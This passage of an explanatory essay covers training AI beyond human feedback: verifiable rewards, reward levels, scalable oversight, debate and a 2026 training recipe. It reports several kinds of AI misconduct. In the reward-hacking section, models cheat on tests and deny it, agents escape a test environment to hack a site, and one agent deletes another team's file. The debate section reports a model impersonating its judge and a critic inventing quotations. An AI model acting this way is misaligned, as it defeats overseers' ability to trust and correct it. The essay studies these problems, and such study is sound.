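The tests that developers use to evaluate a successor model can also help train it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's output and sets the reward, so developers need neither raters nor a reward model. Rewards from measured results have produced many of the clearest cases of AI outperforming the best people, first in games and then in mathematics. But many important tasks have no good automatic check, and a model may learn to pass a check without doing the task.

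### Training on a group of eight answers

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments on new abilities, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the problem is a maths question with a known answer:

1. The policy writes eight answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program extracts the final number from each one and compares it with the known answer. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
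3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

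A limit keeps any one update small. If the limit is 20% and a token in a correct answer started with a 10% chance, the update stops pushing that chance up once it reaches 12%. The updated policy then writes new answers to more problems, and the cycle repeats.

The program doesn't identify which steps in the reasoning mattered, so if a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, so training has roughly no net effect on a habit that appears in all eight answers. Over many problems, habits become more common if they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

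The size of the push depends on how many answers are correct.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An individual answer has a large effect on training when it is a rare success or a rare failure, but the group's total effect is largest when the model solves the problem about half the time. In a group of eight answers, the correct answers' advantages add up to 2.65 when one is correct and to 4 when four are.

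PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. Developers can use either algorithm with either kind of reward, so the important change from RLHF is the source of the reward.

### What people still have to supply

Unlike a reward model, a program that compares two numbers is as accurate on the millionth answer as on the first, so developers can train against it for much longer. They can also reuse each known answer as often as they like. If training visits 10,000 problems 20 times each and makes 64 attempts per visit, it produces 12.8 million rewards without anyone having to read the attempts.

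People still choose the problems and write the answers or tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* therefore puts a known answer to a single problem in the same category as a rater's preference between two outputs. In both cases a person has supervised one task, and the next task needs a new answer or preference. This supervision is expensive in expert fields, where few people can write the problems and fewer can solve them.

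Automatic checks are also sometimes wrong. An answer-matching program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and a set of tests may accept a program that fails on untested inputs. A formal proof checker is much more reliable, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### From Go to open problems in mathematics

A system rewarded for winning can find good moves that human experts would judge to be bad. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move was so unusual that the experts commenting on the game were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that human evaluators might have given such a move a thumbs-down. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, but AlphaZero learned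 chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, and MuZero later mastered many games without being told the rules.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs of this kind didn't progress from games and simulations to open-ended problems. A game has a precise reward and a simulator that can run millions of times, but most real tasks have neither.

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 such proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Humans wrote only about a thousandth of all the proofs, but AlphaProof would have been far less likely to find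 its early successes without them.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed that the method also works in ordinary language. Programs checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against prepared tests. DeepSeek said that it had simply provided the right incentives and that the model had developed advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. The dispute about sharpening described earlier is over whether such strategies are new or the base model could already use them.

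By 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians:

- In May, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented ten more results, in fields that included coding theory, group theory and cryptography. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one.
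- In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started on 1 September and used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the millions of dollars. It had a solution about a week later.
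- In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that came via Claude.

These results show that AI can go beyond what any person has proved, but they don't show how much verifiable rewards contributed. OpenAI called the model behind the May disproof "unreleased", and Axios called the one behind the Navier–Stokes solution "internal", but neither description explains how the company trained the model. Verifiable rewards very probably played a part, since they work best in mathematics, and so did the number of attempts, since 10,000 agents can try many approaches at once and abandon those that fail.

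People may also have influenced the direction of the search. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from their work. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is sound, but it can't determine which of many possible arguments is worth spending a million dollars of computing on.

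### When there is no exact answer

Most tasks fall between arithmetic, which has one right answer, and poetry, which has none. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* sorts the possible sources of reward and experience into five levels by how much work people must keep doing during training.

| Level | Where the rewards come from | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgement for each task | Mostly people |
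| L1 | Reward models, marking guidelines and AI judges that reuse human standards | Mostly people |
| L2 | The model's own confidence or consistency, existing reference texts, or results in an environment | Mostly people |
| L3 | As in L2 | The training process generates, finds or selects them, within limits set by people |
| L4 | Rewards adapt together with the policy | Tasks and environments adapt too, and people set only the aims and safety limits and carry out audits |

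Standard RLHF covers L0 and L1, because people make the comparisons and a reward model reuses them. A higher level requires less continuing human work, but it isn't necessarily more capable or safer, and each step up introduces new ways for the reward to be wrong.

At L1, a popular method for open-ended tasks is the rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should do. A rubric for medical advice might include checking what other drugs the patient takes, warning about dangerous symptoms and avoiding a diagnosis the evidence can't support. An AI judge marks each item, and the share of items satisfied becomes the reward. Training for Baichuan-M2, a medical model, combined generated rubrics with a simulated patient, so that a whole consultation could be marked instead of a single reply. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses an AI verifier to mark proofs written in ordinary language for correctness, completeness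 and rigour.

Rubrics make human standards easier to apply consistently, but they can't reward a quality that nobody listed. They can also fail to separate answers. If all eight answers to a prompt satisfy nine items out of ten, every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Some methods compare the answers with each other and convert the results into scores, which brings back the comparisons that RLHF started with. Others rewrite the rubric as the policy improves.

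A different problem arises when a task has a clear result but many steps. A single verdict at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Math-Shepherd estimates this by having a model finish the solution several times from each point:

reward for a step = continuations that reach the known answer / continuations tried

If six of eight continuations from the third step reach the correct answer but only one of eight from the fourth step does, the fourth step is probably the mistake. This method doesn't require anyone to label the steps, but someone still has to supply the correct final answer. The labels it produces can be less accurate than labels from people or AI judges.

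Some L2 methods reward agreement, so they don't need a known answer. The model answers a question eight times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward. This works if the model is usually right. If five of the eight answers contain the same mistake and the other three are correct, each wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.77 and each correct one gets −1.29. Training then makes the mistake more common. Rewarding confidence has the same weakness, since a model can be confident and wrong.

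Results in an environment, such as whether code runs or whether a computer agent changed a setting, are better evidence because they don't depend on what the model believes. But a program may still have to interpret what happened. ZeroGUI, a method for training agents to use ordinary software, gives an AI judge the instructions and screenshots of the agent's work. It doesn't show the judge the agent's own claim to have succeeded, and it gives a reward only if repeated judgements all agree that the agent succeeded.

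### When the system sets its own tasks

Even a perfect checker is of little use once the model has solved all the available problems. At L3, the training process produces new ones. One model may propose tasks while another tries to solve them, and the proposer adjusts the difficulty to suit the solver. The table of advantages shows why this helps, since the solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves and most from those with success rates in the middle.

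Self-play in Go was an early and very successful version. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, and the rules decide who won. Outside games, generated tasks can be impossible, trivial or too similar to one another, and a simulated environment may behave differently from the real one. At L4 the tasks, rewards and policy can adapt to each other until the system scores higher on its own measures but performs no better, or even worse, on outside ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, which describes L4 as an idealised loop, therefore recommends measuring the quality of the feedback and tasks separately from the policy's ability.

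David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more radical aim of doing without human data altogether. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Huang and Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn. Silver has told people he wants "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

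Silver argues that language models are limited by what people already know. Sutton is pursuing a related idea at his company, Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that the world is too complex for any simulator to capture, so agents have to keep learning from it. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI believe language models still have a lot of room to improve.

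The case for starting from nothing is strongest in Go, where even two random players will finish a game and one of them will win. A system that knew no language would almost never write a sensible sentence by chance, let alone a useful contract. It would also have to learn law, manners and humour, which people invented and which can't be worked out from physics. An agent could learn these by living among people and observing how they respond, and Silver and Sutton allow for people as part of the environment. But the system would then be learning from human behaviour, and more slowly than it could by reading.

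### Slow results and narrow skills

Reinforcement learning needs many results, and some results take years. In the robot-factory experiment described earlier, the model spent about 450 training steps with almost no success before its breakthrough. If each step had taken a month to produce results, those steps alone would have taken more than 37 years. Running more attempts in parallel gives more information per step, but it doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner.

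Some real-world trials can't be repeated. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could be rewarded according to measured carbon dioxide levels, but there is only one atmosphere, so nobody could try several policies from the same starting point and compare them. They also suggest that agents could use simulators or learn to predict the effects of their actions before taking them. This would be much faster than waiting for measured results, but the predictions could be wrong. A policy trained extensively against a simulator can exploit its errors, just as it would exploit a reward model's.

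Measurements can also miss what people care about. Exam results are a reasonable reward for teaching Spanish, but a tutor who optimised for them would spend a lot of time on exam technique and perhaps very little on conversation.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training on tasks with quick results and hoping that the skills carry over. Pan and colleagues list limited generality as a drawback of verifiable rewards, because each check is specific to its task. They consider RLHF suitable for broad qualities such as helpfulness but ill-suited to rigorous reasoning. Experiments on whether skills carry over have had mixed results. The Databricks search agent improved on four kinds of task it hadn't trained on, while another model trained to search documents became no better at mathematics. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to excel in practically every field, so it matters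 a great deal whether a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is also better at negotiating a treaty. These experiments don't come close to testing transfer between such different fields.

### Cheating on the check

A model trained against a check learns whatever passes the check. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the example of unit tests, which only partly measure whether code works. Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways and that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit.

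Suppose that in the group of eight answers, one program really works, three pass the tests by cheating and four fail. All four that pass get an advantage of 1. If the tests had detected the cheating, the working program would have had an advantage of 2.65 and each cheating program −0.38. Undetected cheating therefore makes the model cheat more often and also reinforces the working program less. If cheating is easier than the task, the model may never learn the task.

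Cheating is common among the strongest models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

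In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's report.

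| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These are rates for finished models, so they don't show how much the models cheated during training. A low rate could mean that the developer used better checks, or that it later trained the model to stop cheating. Still, the model with the lowest rate is also one of the strongest, which suggests that training a very capable model doesn't inevitably produce one that cheats.

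Developers have a commercial reason to fix the cheating they can see, because customers want code that works. They have much less evidence to work from when nobody notices the cheating. Preventing it requires someone or something that can tell a real solution from a fake one, which for work beyond human ability is the same problem that human raters face. Learning to cheat may also lead to other misbehaviour. InternetUA's report mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

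### Who chooses what to measure?

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines measurements and adjusts to the user's satisfaction. Some AI safety researchers object that this doesn't solve the hardest part, which is choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Even if the measurements were perfect, a sufficiently capable agent rewarded for its user's fitness might do best by forcing the user to exercise all day. Adding more measurements gives the network more goals to choose from, but that doesn't help if a very capable system pursuing any one of them would cause something terrible.

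User feedback would correct many mistakes at first, as it does now. But it corrects them only after they happen, and a system that plans well could foresee the correction and hide its actions or prevent people from interfering. The critics conclude that this approach would keep producing better products until the systems became capable enough to resist correction.

The argument shows persuasively that there is no known solution, but less persuasively that the outcome would be bad. Nobody has shown that every possible combination of measurements is dangerous. The critics also have in mind agents that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards, whereas a pretrained language model starts with many human habits, including some decent ones. An agent that could force people to exercise against their will would also have to be capable, so the objection is about control and doesn't weaken the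 case that this kind of training could produce capable agents.

Training still needs a lot of human judgement even when instruments supply every reward. If an agent is meant to improve fitness, for example, someone has to decide that fitness means more than a low heart rate, and to notice when the agent is pursuing the wrong measure of it. Both jobs become harder for a person to do alone as the systems become more capable.

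## Can AI assistance keep human judgement useful on tasks people cannot check?

Leike drew this difficulty as a graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the hardest tasks that people can reliably judge stay about the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross. He hoped to avoid this through scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate AI, so that their judgement improves as AI does.

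The idea assumes that checking work is easier than doing it. A person might never find a certain bug in a large program, but she can often confirm it if an assistant names the faulty line and gives an input that makes the program fail. Leike was less sure about economic policy, where people may have no good way to tell which policies work. An assistant could warn that a policy will cause trouble in ten years, but nobody could check the warning by running the policy.

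Researchers also need to know whether an assistant helps, which is hard to measure when nobody can tell which judgements are right. Leike suggests adding a subtle flaw to a real answer, then showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without the assistant's help. Researchers then count how often evaluators find the flaw. The results apply to real mistakes only if the planted flaws resemble them.

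### Written principles instead of raters

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the raters' choices with choices made by a model:

1. People write a list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers.
2. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
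3. A model compares pairs of new answers under a principle. Its choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

In the original version, people still made the comparisons for helpfulness. Where a model makes the comparisons, people choose the principles but not the rewards, so this part of the training isn't human feedback even on the broad reading of "by itself".

AI feedback is cheap, but an AI judge can make the same mistakes as the model it trains. Kim and colleagues note that AI judges favour their own writing, and that errors can build up when each round of training depends on the previous round's output.

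A judge can also be too easy to fool. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the only source of reward. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the trained model's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The trained model exploited the judge even sooner when the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, as in ordinary RLHF.

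### What a model can learn by judging itself

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the idea of "sharpening" to explain how a model could improve by judging its own answers. Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, so training a model towards the answers it rates highly can improve its output without adding any information.

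In their simplest case, a model's rating of an answer is the log of the probability it gives to that answer. Putting r = log p₀ into the formula for RLHF's ideal policy gives:

q(y) = p₀(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At β = 0.25 the exponent is 5, and the probabilities become 92%, 7% and 1%. This makes the model much more reliable if the first answer is correct, but if the second is correct, the model's chance of being right falls from 30% to 7%.

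Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's own probabilities can identify its correct answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, kept the one the model rated most probable, and compared its accuracy with that of an answer produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Across seven models and six tests, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in 18. Some gains were large, but the method lowered accuracy often enough that it needs an outside check.

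They also proved a limit on cost. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of:

1 / (the starting model's probability of the answer it rates highest)

If that probability is one in a million, the method needs on the order of a million samples, before allowing for other factors. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can avoid needing this many samples if the possible models have enough structure that one answer gives information about others.

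AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without new information, but the rules of Go corrected it whenever it misjudged a position. A language model that judges its own legal arguments has no such correction, and it can't find out whether an untested drug works by judging its own answers.

### Critics that leave the verdict to people

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws and lets a person decide whether they matter. In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike described in 2023, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read model-written critiques.

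OpenAI later tried this on code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described them, and the team used RLHF to train a critic to point the bugs out. Leike reported in 2024 that the critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. He estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using about 30 times as much computation in pretraining. But the test used the same kind of planted bugs as the training.

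In the more important test, people had to tell working programs from failing ones without running them. They were more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the critic's skill at finding bugs improved their judgement.

Better models may not be enough to keep human judgement useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to critique. Researchers in the same area have also found that critics sometimes invent problems.

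People and models can still make up for each other's weaknesses. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a model was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when its confidence was low. Developers could therefore send only the low-confidence cases to raters. This stops being useful once the model is more accurate than people on those cases too.

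Software developers already use critic models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every change developers propose to OpenAI's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. OpenAI trained the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms because developers have limited attention. An automatic check used in training can be set to catch more errors, even if it raises more false alarms.

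*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no frontier developer has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's reviewer is a reasonable counterexample if "production" includes checking code before people accept it. The reviewer is weaker evidence that aided human judgement can train a better model. A positive reaction to one of its comments doesn't show that the comment was right, and Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

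The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, so they may have the same blind spots. Suppose a person misses 20% of bugs and the reviewer misses 10%. Only 2% of bugs escape both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% escape if the reviewer misses only bugs that the person would also miss.

### Setting two systems against each other

*When does debate help a weak judge* compares the problem to paying an expert according to how good her answer looks to a non-expert. On large tasks, the expert does best by being persuasive. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second expert who gains by exposing flaws in the first expert's answer. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and the verdict determines each system's reward.

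If a long argument leads to a false conclusion, at least one of its steps must be false. One debater can point to the part that contains the error, and the other must defend that part by breaking it into smaller ones. They repeat this until they reach a single step that the judge can check. If each round divides the disputed part into ten, an argument with a million steps takes six rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE this way. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of problems the judge could settle by checking one written proof.

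Perfect play requires the honest debater to find the error in the opponent's argument, which may be impossible in practice. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each looks 99.9% certain. If errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, yet every step the judge inspects will look fine. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flawed step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In a later proposal, prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of naming the false one. Its guarantees depend on further assumptions.

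Debates run in practice are usually much simpler than those described in the theory. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used one continuous dialogue with no tree of smaller claims, and accepted that some questions might take extreme effort to resolve or be impossible to resolve.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for each statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

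Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, which could be the true or the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So the opposing argument helped people correct false beliefs. But if the debate figures come from 92 people, as the percentages suggest, 57.6% is too close to the 50% expected from chance to rule out guessing. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

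*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for people, and results with AI judges have been mixed since. Debate helps most clearly when the debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't seen, but part of that benefit comes simply from the judge seeing the evidence.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The last column of the table compares this setup with one in which the proposer argued unopposed. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

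| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

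A simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This explanation of when debate helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

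A very weak judge may find arguments between experts hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### Training through debate

These experiments tested judges without training a policy against their verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early test, found that training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points.

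Kenton and colleagues went further in their mathematics experiment and measured whether the policy itself improved. They trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters more in practice because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training. The policy outperformed its judge, which could solve only 67% of the problems itself.

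The critic had a word limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

This is some evidence that weak judges can train stronger systems, but the judge and the policy were both Gemini models with similar training. A person may misunderstand a superhuman system in ways that a smaller version of it wouldn't. Mathematics also has definite answers, and the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right.

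### Checking a long program in parts

Some work is too long for any one person to judge, even with a list of flaws. Suppose an AI system has written a 50,000-line program for a hospital pharmacy. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 250 hours to read it. With invented but plausible figures, she could delegate most of the checking:

1. An assistant divides the program into 100 modules and writes down what each must do. She spends 15 minutes on each description, making sure that together they add up to what the hospital needs. This takes 25 hours.
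2. Other assistants examine the modules and report 60 suspected bugs, each with an input that should trigger it. She spends ten minutes confirming or rejecting each report, or ten hours in all.
3. She reads five random modules in full to check on the assistants, which takes 12.5 hours.
4. She compares the program with a rival version that she has checked in the same way, and chooses the better one. Her choice provides the training signal.

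She has spent 47.5 hours on the program instead of 250. Random checks are much more likely to reveal a careless assistant than a single hidden flaw. If the assistants overlooked serious bugs in ten modules, her sample would include at least one of those modules 42% of the time, compared with 5% if they overlooked a bug in just one.

In recursive reward modelling, developers train the assistants with human feedback too. Leike divides the tasks into levels, and people can judge level-one tasks unaided. For example, they can check whether a reported bug is real. Assistants trained on those tasks help people judge level-two tasks, such as writing the whole program, and assistants trained at level two help with level three. If a bug shows up only in a complicated test, the reviewer may need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

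Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same kind of division to produce answers. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the current model answer them, and she combines the results. Developers then train the next model to give the combined answer directly, so it can take on larger parts in the next round. The person decides how to divide the question and combine the answers, but may never check the whole result.

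OpenAI tried a related method on whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each stage without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible, but only about 5% were as good as human-written ones.

Dividing a task can also hide mistakes. One pharmacy software module might record doses in milligrams while another reads them as micrograms. If the modules' descriptions don't mention units, each module will match its description, and assistants who each see only one module will find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that people must understand a task well enough to divide it and combine the results. A new scientific theory might make sense only as a whole, and people might need to understand it before they could divide it into sensible parts.

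Leike also thinks it is hard to know when to trust an assistant. A capable model might be better than its trainers at telling which tasks they can check, and might do honest work only on those.

### How far ahead can the stronger system be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which a "guard" tried to see through or stop an adversary. The guard had to judge a debate, find a backdoor in a program, identify a killer in the party game Mafia, or prevent an AI's escape in a simulated crisis. The researchers rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess, which gives:

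chance that the guard succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − guard's rating)/400))

They then estimated the success rate against an adversary 400 points ahead in general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking. It was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. The rate for debate is much higher only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

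These estimates already account for a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. The table applies their formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game.

| Steps | Guard is 600 points better than an equally able adversary | Guard has no such advantage |
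|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 2% |
| 10 | 68% | 0.03% |

A chain helps when catching a cheat is much easier than cheating, and makes matters worse otherwise. In the backdoor game, stronger models improved faster as attackers than as guards, though mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

The games are better evidence about control, where a single missed backdoor could be disastrous, than about capability. Training can tolerate random errors, but a success rate doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic.

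### When a person still decides

On the broad reading, the pharmacy reviewer is still giving human feedback, because she makes the final choice. Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't qualify, because a model made every judgement. It would qualify if the judge were a reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on debates, but the policy could then exploit that model's errors, as in ordinary RLHF.

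Long chains of assistants make it harder to tell whether human judgement is still useful. At level five, a person may still give the final approval, but if she approves whatever her assistants recommend, their recommendations determine the reward. Developers could test for this by adapting Leike's planted flaws. They could make the assistants endorse some work that the developers know is faulty, and count how often she still rejects it.

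## What else do the strongest models of 2026 rely on?

No developer is known to have built a leading model from human judgements alone, even when AI assistants help the people judging. In the best-documented recipes of 2026, preference training is a short stage that mainly improves how a model deals with people, and most of the model's ability comes from elsewhere. This is good evidence about what works best for the money, but weaker evidence about what RLHF could do, because no published experiment has given it the budget of a frontier training run.

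### One model from start to finish

In October 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super together with its training recipe and much of its data. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for any one token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

1. NVIDIA started from the base model of an earlier Nemotron and trained it on another trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger Nemotron base model.
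2. It continued pretraining on selected text. This included 100 billion tokens with a tenth of the mix set aside for Indian languages, 35 billion to let the model handle inputs of up to a million tokens, and 65 billion of software engineering, such as whole code repositories, bug reports paired with fixes, and records of AI agents at work.
3. Supervised fine-tuning taught it conversation, reasoning and agent work, and added the ability to interpret images.
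4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed, on tasks that ranged from olympiad-level programming to searching companies' financial filings.
5. NVIDIA applied RLHF.
6. It trained specialist models for video, visual tools and alignment, then trained the main model to match them.

The second stage had large effects, though it involves no reward and comes after most of the pretraining. Scores on school maths problems in 11 Indian languages rose from 72.7% to 82.5%. To test the software text, NVIDIA applied the same fine-tuning to two versions of the model, one trained on that text and one not. With one harness (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands), the text raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, from 48.4% to 61.8%. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found smaller gains, of 3.5 to 7.0 points,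 for a smaller Nemotron model on three tests of this kind.

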